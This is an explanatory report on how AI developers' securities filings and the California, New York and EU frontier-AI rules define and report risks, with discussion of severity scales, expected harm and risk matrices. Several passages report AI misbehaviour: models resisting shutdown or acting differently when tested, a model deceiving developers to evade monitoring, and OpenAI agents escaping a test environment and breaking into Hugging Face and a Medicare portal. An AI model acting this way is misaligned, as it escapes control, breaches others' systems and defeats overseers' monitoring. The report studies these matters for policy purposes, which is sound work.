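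When Anthropic ends a warning by describing the effect on its business, harm to others can become one item on a list. For example, it warns that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News, it says this could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely and so hurt the business. Of these, only safety incidents might injure anyone outside the company, and Anthropic gives them no more weight here than the other two.

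The blogger thezvi complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and "only in the passive voice". The passage warns about what could happen if advanced systems "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with a high degree of autonomy. It doesn't specify who would allow this, although Anthropic is one of the companies that would decide.

Other passages describe dangers to the public that a safety researcher would want to know about, with no mention of profits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic on the use of AI to design biological weapons, and on economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also admits that models might resist being shut down, and that models that help build their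 successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. In the September draft, the company conceded that a model's safety is much harder to assess when the model realises it is being tested.

Anthropic is also unusually specific compared with other companies in their filings. It disclosed the break-ins by four of its own models, whereas only about 1% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched led a company to refer to the incident in revised warnings. By contrast, Gizmodo reports that an earlier prospectus covering SpaceX's chatbot, Grok, mentioned its ability to make "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" as something that could cause reputational damage or a backlash from users and advertisers. Those are risks to the company, and they are not the main concern for a woman whose face appears in such an image.

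Anthropic's warnings still contain few figures that would help anyone judge the danger to the public. In the September draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive" without stating how much it spends. It also left out a relevant figure it had given elsewhere that month: about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

Investors may not miss such figures. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" means for AI companies' ability to grow. thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically.

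Comparing Anthropic's warnings with OpenAI's would be useful. OpenAI submitted its own paperwork confidentially in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that the company delayed its share sale to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The Business Times expects a listing in 2027 at the earliest, so outsiders may have to wait for a public version.

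### Why companies leave harms out

Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it. Several of their results fit this view. Companies disclose the risks of discrimination and privacy breaches, whose victims can complain or sue, far more often than social harms. Companies missed 42% of incidents involving fraud and manipulation. Many of these were scams that other people ran on the companies' platforms, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

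Their account of social harms is less convincing. They argue that no individual has a claim because these harms fall on the public at large. But by their own count, only 63 of the 169 social system harms affected society as a whole, and companies missed nearly all of the 169 regardless of who was hurt. The Turkish news outlets were identifiable organisations with measurable losses. They may still have had no claim, but that would be because they had no legal right to Google's traffic, not because the harm had no identifiable victim.

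Other explanations are possible. Managers may not have noticed the harm, may have noticed it and honestly judged that no investor would care, or may have known that it mattered and hoped nobody would ask. In each case, the filing would leave out the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat an omitted incident as evidence that a company broke the law.

A company's motives are just as hard to judge when it does disclose. Risk factors are supposed to explain what could hurt an investment, so Anthropic's frequent references to "our business" reveal little about what its executives care about, though they could sound callous. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, so the 93 pages aren't strong evidence of candour either. The executives may be truly worried, and at the same time their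 lawyers may want to be able to show that they warned everyone. The warnings may also help sell the shares, because Anthropic presents itself as the company best placed to handle the dangers it describes.

Better data on costs would help show whether companies applied the investor test correctly. Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, and they suggest linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices. If the undisclosed incidents were expensive, companies either withheld information that mattered to investors or badly misjudged its importance. If the incidents cost almost nothing, the companies probably applied the test correctly, but the public still learned nothing from their filings about the people who were hurt.

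## What frontier AI laws treat as a reportable risk

Laws in California, New York and the EU base AI developers' reporting duties on danger to other people rather than on what investors want to know. The two American laws mostly cover catastrophes. The EU's rules also cover a single serious injury, though the public is unlikely to see the report.

### California's definition

The central term in California's SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

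- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet every part of the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the three pathways as alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is.

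The word "material" has two meanings in this definition. In "material risk" it means that the danger has to be significant, and in "materially contribute" it means that the model has to have made a real difference to the outcome. The statute doesn't define these phrases or the word "foreseeable", and it doesn't give a minimum probability, so developers have to judge how remote a danger must be before they can leave it out.

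The definition doesn't mention investors, and a separate section almost excludes them by providing that a loss in share value doesn't count as damage to property. Suppose a model's cyberattack on a bank would cost $300 million to repair and knock $5 billion off the bank's share price. Only the $300 million counts, so the risk falls below the threshold, although a shareholder would care far more about the $5 billion. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators added this exclusion as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns.

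However, the definition covers "tangible or intangible" property without requiring that it belong to someone else. If a runaway model destroyed $2 billion of its own developer's equipment, the loss would seem to count.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which sounds much more like securities law. Legislators didn't specify whose decisions a falsehood would have to affect, but they wrote that the law's purpose was to inform "the government and the public", so those are presumably the readers who matter.

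### How much help is too much

California's phrase "materially contribute" will be hard to apply to weapons. Suppose a trained biologist kills 60 people in an attack after a model corrected one mistake in his method. The model's contribution looks material if he would otherwise have given up, but slight if he would have found the mistake himself within a week. The statute doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material. The first version of New York's law was stricter about causation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". California's law uses neither phrase, so a smaller contribution may be enough.

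The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which is the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. This resolves part of the difficulty with marginal risk, because a developer can exclude information found in a textbook but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. The exclusion applies only to information, so it does not cover a model that plans an attack and carries it out.

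The second exclusion is for lawful activity by the federal government. If the military lawfully used a model in a strike that killed 60 people, the definition would exclude those deaths, however much the model contributed. The third exclusion is for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

### Five hundred separate deaths

The number of deaths in the definition changed during drafting. An earlier version of the bill that the California State Assembly analysed set it at more than 100. For many harms, though, the rest of the definition's wording matters more than this number.

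If the dosing chatbot killed 500 children in a year, in 500 different homes, the total would be ten times the threshold, but no single incident would have killed more than one child. A lawyer might argue that the release of the faulty model was the single incident and that all 500 deaths arose from it. Even if a court agreed, or the law dropped the single-incident rule, the deaths would still not count, because the chatbot didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and a pharmacist who carelessly made the same mistake would not be committing murder or assault.

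The rule matters more when a model does follow one of the pathways. For example, a model could escape its developer's control and tamper with insulin pumps in 500 homes over a year, killing one person each time. The developer could call these 500 incidents with one death each, and the state could reply that the escape was one incident that caused all 500 deaths. The state's reading seems better because the definition includes evading control among the things a model can do in the incident, but "single incident" is also undefined.

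The developer would have to report the pump deaths anyway, because SB 53 has a second, lower test for events that have already happened. It calls them critical safety incidents, and there are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
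- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

One death from an escaped model is enough. Five hundred from a badly informed one are not.

Another gap appeared in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), Pho reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Two of the law's four incident categories require an injury, and nobody was injured. A third requires a catastrophe. According to the Assembly committee's analysis,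 legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". For the same reason, SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

OpenAI then asked for a change to California's AI safety laws, proposing that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, California published broader recommendations for AI legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

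For now, these are the main reports under SB 53. "Large" developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What California requires | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, from large developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report, including risk summaries from large developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
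| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, from large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | No |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if imminent | No, but the state reports anonymised totals to the legislature and governor each year from 2027 |

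A large developer that fails to file a report or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original test, "critical harm", as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with the four kinds of critical safety incident and the exclusion of losses in share value.

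New York is stricter than California about procedure. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating. In California, a developer can choose any reasonable schedule for internal-use summaries, but in New York the state has to agree to the schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

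| What New York requires | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, from large developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report, including risk summaries from large developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | With each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
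| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, from large developers | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Quarterly | No |
| Critical safety incident | The same office, and another suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | No, but the office reports anonymised totals to state leaders each year from 2028 |

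The office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Narayan proposes that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials compare information, but the reports would remain confidential. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

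### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act's test for advanced general-purpose models uses the term "systemic risk" and has no death toll or damage figure. The details are in a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers that don't sign the code have to show compliance another way. The relevant part, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists three essential features of a systemic risk: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale.

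The Code lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the test isn't one of financial loss, even though it mentions a market. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also consider whether other risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power, are systemic.

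A model's dosing errors might not qualify even here, because weaker models make them too and the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. But the Code lists unreliable performance as a possible source of systemic risk, so a developer would have to consider the problem before dismissing it.

For each systemic risk, the developer has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in line with the AI Act's definition of risk. It can do this with numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or with words. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" on its own and "probability: unlikely" paired with "impact: high". Allowing words is sensible when nobody has the data for a number, but two developers could use "moderate" for very different dangers.

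The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set for itself in advance. These are normally a series of tiers. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can't go ahead until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

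The estimate only loosely constrains the decision. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of harm. A company could therefore rate manipulation as "unlikely" but "high" impact and still approve the model because it scored below the next capability tier. The Code doesn't specify how unlikely a high-impact harm must be to be acceptable, but the company must justify its reasoning to the European AI Office and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

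That is still a firmer requirement than in either American state. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer must describe its approach to catastrophic risk and follow that approach, but neither law sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop. The first version of New York's law banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, but the amended law has no such ban.

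### One death, one report

The European rules on serious incidents differ most from the American ones. A developer that signs the Code must report when its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to serious harm, or when it suspects this with reasonable likelihood. The deadline runs from when it learns of the model's involvement and depends on what happened:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
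- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a person's death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

If the girl with liver damage lived in the EU and the developer learned what had happened, it would have 15 days to tell the AI Office. The developer would also have to report all 500 deaths, though it could combine similar cases that occurred close together in one report. A break-in like the one at Medicare would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it happened to a European agency. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency.

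The first report has to identify the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and the model involved, which is most of what a harm entry needs. Developers also have to look for cases in sources such as news reports, police reports and incident databases, and give other companies a way to report them. This reporting route is important because the pharmacy company may know about the girl long before the developer does.

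| What the EU Code requires | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of approval, with an assessment at least yearly | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report, with risk estimates and the case for going ahead | AI Office, normally unredacted | By release, with up to 15 business days' delay in some cases, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A summary, on the same condition |
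| Serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks until resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that | The Code doesn't require it |

The AI Office should therefore learn much more about who has been hurt than California or New York will. A parent choosing a chatbot may learn no more than before, because the public summaries cover the developer's risk assessments and safeguards but not its incidents.

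### Models used inside the company

Some of the most dangerous models aren't available to the public. Developers often run a new model internally for weeks or months before release, sometimes without the usual safeguards and with access to the company's own code. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before the company announced it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

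California's and New York's laws clearly cover internal use but don't specify what an assessment of it should contain. Delaney and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act doesn't state whether it covers internal use, although the Code requires signatories to protect against insider threats and to describe how they use their models to develop other models.

Their guide, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single form of report that would suit all three regimes. It covers two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals one. For each, the developer has to address three questions:

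- Does the model or person have the means to cause serious harm without being caught?
- Is there a motive, or any sign of an inclination to cause harm?
- Do permissions and monitoring leave an opportunity?

The internal OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach shows how this would work. It was able to break into a server. Evidence about motive could come from records of earlier incidents and from tests in which a model has a chance to misbehave and appears to be unmonitored. The agent had the opportunity because it had internet access and lacked the safeguards of public models. Delaney and colleagues recommend a comprehensive update within 14 days if an incident seriously undermines the developer's case for safety, with quarterly reports as a backstop. The breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, so an internal-use summary might be the only required report where California's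 officials could read about a similar one.

The guide recommends candour that neither American law requires. Developers should present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, admit uncertainty and explain why they left evidence out. They would put details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, since those details could help a thief. These are good rules, but the three questions mostly concern how likely harm is, so a developer could answer all of them and still give officials little idea of how many people might be hurt.

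The guide's standard for safety is also more lenient than SB 53's in one respect. Delaney and colleagues suggest arguing that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of "publicly available AI systems and other tools". SB 53 has an exclusion for public information, but developers can't count other AI models as public sources. So if dangerous models were already on the market, a company could meet the guide's standard and still have a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The guide's baseline also rises whenever anyone releases a more dangerous model. Delaney and colleagues partly allow for this by advising developers covered by SB 53 to file at least a brief report even when an internal model is no riskier than public ones.

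Officials will find it hard to confirm that these reports are accurate without access to the models and the systems around them, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges. Outside testing is a partial remedy, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. The paper also suggests that developers publish redacted versions of the summaries they already send to the states, which would take little extra work and give the public its first regular view of these models.

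## Measuring severity and exposure, and combining them

The EU's code of practice lets developers rate risks in words such as "moderate". Readers can compare such ratings only if they know how many injuries, deaths or dollars each word stands for. A severity scale defines each level in advance.

### Building a severity scale

Hoffmann and Frase sorted AI harms by kind in their framework for CSET but left severity for a future version. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius describes a five-level severity scale he built on their categories to rate incidents in a public database. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts. Their version covers ten kinds of harm.

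| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
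| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breaches affecting more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy |

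On this scale, the girl's liver damage is a Minor harm because she survived. Liver damage in 300 children would also be Minor if they all survived, because ratings in the physical column depend on the number of victims only when someone dies. The label makes sense on a scale that extends to human extinction, but a parent who read "minor harm" in a safety report wouldn't know the scale went that far. Higher up, Severe covers everything from 100 deaths to a million.

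The money column has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Some risks already cost the world more than $10 billion a year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the minimum for the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion, but they did not raise the maximum for the level below.

A level also doesn't mean the same thing in every column. For example, election interference and a broken leg are both Minor. Mylius intends the levels only for comparing harms of the same kind. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) instead sets six levels by number of deaths, with steps that grow larger towards the top, and converts each level into equivalent amounts of money and lost jobs. This makes different harms comparable, but it requires someone to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

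Even within one column, the level numbers only rank harms. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), an evaluation of medical chatbots, scores answers from 0 to 5. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. Adding up scores would make five suggestions as harmless as the rinse look as dangerous as stopping insulin. The evaluators therefore give each answer the score of the worst thing in it, and separately count the risk categories it contains.

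Mylius used a language model to apply the scale. It rated summaries of the harms instead of the original news reports, because commentary in the reports had caused errors in its ratings. His spot checks suggested that about 20% of its ratings might differ from a human's by one or two levels. On the financial scale, a two-level error can mean rating a $500,000 loss as a loss of several billion dollars. MIT, which publishes the current version of the tracker, says the model now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the study behind this claim has not been published yet.

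Readers can also misjudge what the top severity levels contain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of self-driving vehicle incidents were rated Negligible or Minor. Two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, were not rated Severe. The paper infers that the ratings measure effects on regulation or society rather than injuries. A simpler explanation may be that a single death is only Substantial on a scale like Mylius's. Either way, someone who searched the Severe incidents for deaths would miss both crashes.

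### Separate ratings in car safety

Severity scales like Mylius's often mix how badly each person is hurt with how many people are hurt. A data breach, for example, can rise from Minor to Severe only because it affects more people. Car makers keep these questions further apart. Their main standard for the safety of electronic systems is ISO 26262, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), its third part, explains how to analyse hazards at the design stage. Engineers give each hazardous event three ratings, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists:

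- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, "incredible", to E4, high probability. It describes how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault could hurt someone.
- Controllability has four classes, from "controllable in general" to "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

The engineers then combine the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements, or decide that the hazard needs no special requirements. Suppose a car's power steering can suddenly fail. In a car park, the driver can brake, and the worst result is probably a dented door. On a fast bend, the same fault could kill the driver before she can react. The engineers rate the two situations separately. Anyone who disagrees with a resulting level can check which of the three ratings led to it.

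Controllability is the most useful addition for AI. The person who avoids the harm need not be the driver. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. For the dosing chatbot, that person would be the parent who reads the label. Giving 50 times the correct dose might require several bottles of medicine, so most parents would stop and check, but double the correct dose looks ordinary. An evaluator who recorded only the size of each error would miss that the smaller one, though less severe, is harder to catch.

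The standard needs some changes to work for chatbots. It covers hazards from malfunctions but not a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it works when nothing is broken. A language model that gives a wrong dose usually hasn't malfunctioned, so the standard would miss the error. The standard also rates exposure for a single vehicle, so a car model that sells ten million units can get the same exposure class as one that sells ten thousand, whereas an AI report has to include the number of users.

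### People exposed and money exposed

In a securities filing, "exposure" usually means how much a company could lose, while in a safety analysis it means how many people encounter a hazard, how often and for how long. One can change without the other. If the dosing chatbot spreads to a country where families rarely sue, the number of people exposed could double while the developer's potential losses change little. A developer can also risk losing money without putting anyone in danger, for example by promising to pay for more computing power than it can use.

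Some definitions combine the two. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to assess AI risks, quotes a definition of severity from MITRE, an American research organisation. The definition covers negative impacts on "assets, operations, individuals, organizations, the Nation, or society". A company could therefore truthfully give a high severity rating to a fire in its own empty server room, because damage to assets counts.

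The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every AI risk, but rated developers mostly as moderately to highly vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues attribute the developers' ratings to liability, reputational harm and regulatory action, rather than to the direct harms that users and others bear.

### Expected harm

When the necessary numbers exist, an evaluator can combine them:

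expected harm = people exposed × events per person × chance that an event causes harm × severity of that harm

Severity here has to mean the harm to each person hurt, because using a level such as "mass casualties" would count the number of victims twice.

Suppose 500,000 parents use the dosing chatbot and each asks it two questions a year. As in the earlier example, one wrong dose gets past the filter in every 20,000 answers, so each parent can expect 0.0001 wrong doses a year. If one wrong dose in ten injures a child, and the average injury means three weeks in hospital, the calculation is

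500,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 3 weeks = 15 weeks in hospital a year.

That comes to 50 wrong doses and five injured children. Each term also has a different remedy. The developer could stop the model from answering questions about children, improve the filter, tell parents to check the label or direct them to emergency care sooner. If a report gave only the 15 weeks, readers could not tell which of these had worked.

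The average can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose a tenth of the parents can't read the language on the label, and a wrong dose has a 55% chance of injuring their children, compared with 5% for everyone else. The average is still one in ten, but the children of parents who can't read the label would suffer 2.75 of the five expected injuries, more than all the other children combined.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal users

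Real data often supplies only the first two terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied this to about 800 million weekly users:

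800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

This is a count of people at risk. Many of them would have been suicidal even if ChatGPT had never existed, and a good answer may have persuaded some of them to call a friend or a crisis line. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how often the chatbot made things worse. It would have to find out what happened to these people and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

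OpenAI's published figures on the quality of its answers don't supply the missing term. In a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders found that the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would give 108,000, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The grades also don't measure harm, since an answer that falls short of OpenAI's guidelines may do no damage, and someone may come to harm after an answer that meets them.

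OpenAI reported that substandard answers in ordinary use had fallen by an estimated 65%, but did not state how common they were before or after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first leaves ten times as many substandard answers.

The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI explains that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch most real cases. Because real cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the people flagged. If 100 out of every 100,000 users really show signs of suicidal planning, and the system detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the other 99,900 (fewer than one in a thousand), it will flag 150 people, or 0.15%. Forty per cent of those flagged would be false alarms.

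The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to 62.4 million, if nobody appeared twice. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three percentages would count them more than once.

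If ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, applying the old rate would give 1.8 million people. That assumes the 400 million new users resemble the existing ones. If the rate among the new users were 0.05%, perhaps because most used ChatGPT only at work, the total would be 1.4 million. If it were 0.3%, perhaps because more of them were isolated teenagers, the total would be 2.4 million. The model and the detection system would probably also have changed by then. OpenAI warns that its estimates may "change materially" and that later measurements may not be comparable.

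The figure is still useful. Even if the true number were half as large, 600,000 people a week would be enough to justify trained clinicians, careful testing and a serious effort to learn what happens to them. A company that published no estimate would look safer only because its readers had less information.

### Two hundred deaths or one hundred

Even a complete calculation of expected harm leaves something out. Consider two invented systems. The first is a health chatbot with 200 million users, whose bad advice kills one user per million each year:

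200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200 expected deaths a year.

The second is a model that helps biologists design viruses for research. Each year, it has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an accident that kills a million people:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

By this measure the chatbot is twice as dangerous. But the two would produce very different years.

| | Health chatbot | Virus-design model |
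|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths in most years | About 170 to 230 | 0 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | Practically nil | 99.99% |
| Chance of a million deaths in a year | Practically nil | 0.01% |

(The chatbot's range assumes that the deaths are independent of one another. If one faulty update could mislead every user on the same day, its worst year would be much worse.)

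A report should therefore give the distribution (the possible outcomes and their probabilities) as well as the mean. One reason is that the virus model's estimate is harder to check than the chatbot's. After a year, investigators could count the chatbot's victims and check the estimate of 200. A year without an accident would be almost no evidence about the virus model's risk. Even if the true chance of an accident were one in 1,000, ten times the estimate, there would be a 99.9% chance of a year without one. The model's expected deaths would then be 1,000 a year, five times the chatbot's. The virus model has the higher expected deaths whenever the annual chance of an accident exceeds one in 5,000, and it would be very hard to tell from experience whether it does.

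The two dangers also call for different precautions. The chatbot's developer can study each death and gradually improve the product, but the virus model's developer may have no chance to learn from a first failure, so it needs safeguards in place before anything goes wrong. Hospitals can treat a few hundred extra patients spread over a year, but an epidemic that killed a million people would overwhelm them and cause further deaths that the original estimate might not include.

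A good argument for using the mean is that a person killed by the chatbot loses as much as a person killed in an epidemic. If these estimates are right, a government that always dealt with the rarer, larger danger first would leave 200 people to die each year to prevent 100 expected deaths. Others would reply that a million deaths at once could break institutions that survive many smaller tragedies, and so do more damage per death. Readers can take either view if they have the distribution, but a writer who gives only the mean has chosen the first view for them.

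### Multiplying ranks

Companies often lack precise numbers, so they use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Many rank each from 1 to 5 and multiply the ranks to get a score. This score can lead to a quite different answer from the expected-harm formula, even though the calculations look similar.

Suppose each step up the likelihood or severity scale is a tenfold increase. Likelihood 1 is a one in 100,000 chance per year, and severity 1 is one death.

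| Invented danger | Likelihood | Severity | Expected deaths a year | Ranks multiplied | Ranks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned water supply | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 5 (10,000 deaths) | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| Train crash | 3 (1 in 1,000) | 3 (100 deaths) | 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| Factory explosion | 2 (1 in 10,000) | 3 (100 deaths) | 0.01 | 6 | 5 |

The poisoned water supply and the train crash have the same expected harm, but their scores are 5 and 9. The factory explosion even gets a higher score than the poisoning, though it has a tenth of the expected harm.

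The mistake is in the arithmetic. When each step is tenfold, the ranks work like exponents, and to multiply powers of ten one adds the exponents:

10^*a* × 10^*b* = 10^(*a* + *b*)

Adding the ranks therefore puts the three dangers in the right order, but multiplying them gives dangers with two middling ranks a higher score than those with one high and one low. That is a serious flaw in a report on advanced AI, because the disasters that most worry safety researchers are rare and extremely severe.

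Adding the ranks works only if every step on both scales is the same size. The scale Saeri and colleagues used wouldn't meet this condition, because most of its levels for financial loss span a factor of 100, while one level for physical harm spans 100 to a million deaths.

In a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox found mathematical problems even in matrices that use only words or colours and involve no multiplication. According to Julian Talbot's summary (2018), a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When likelier hazards tend to be less severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

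A small example shows how that can happen. A company calls a likelihood "high" if it is above 50% and a harm "high" if it injures more than 50 people. It rates a fault "low" if neither is high and "medium" if one of them is. It then considers three faults:

- a 60% chance of 15 injuries, with 9 expected injuries
- a 40% chance of 35 injuries, with 14 expected injuries
- a 15% chance of 60 injuries, with 9 expected injuries.

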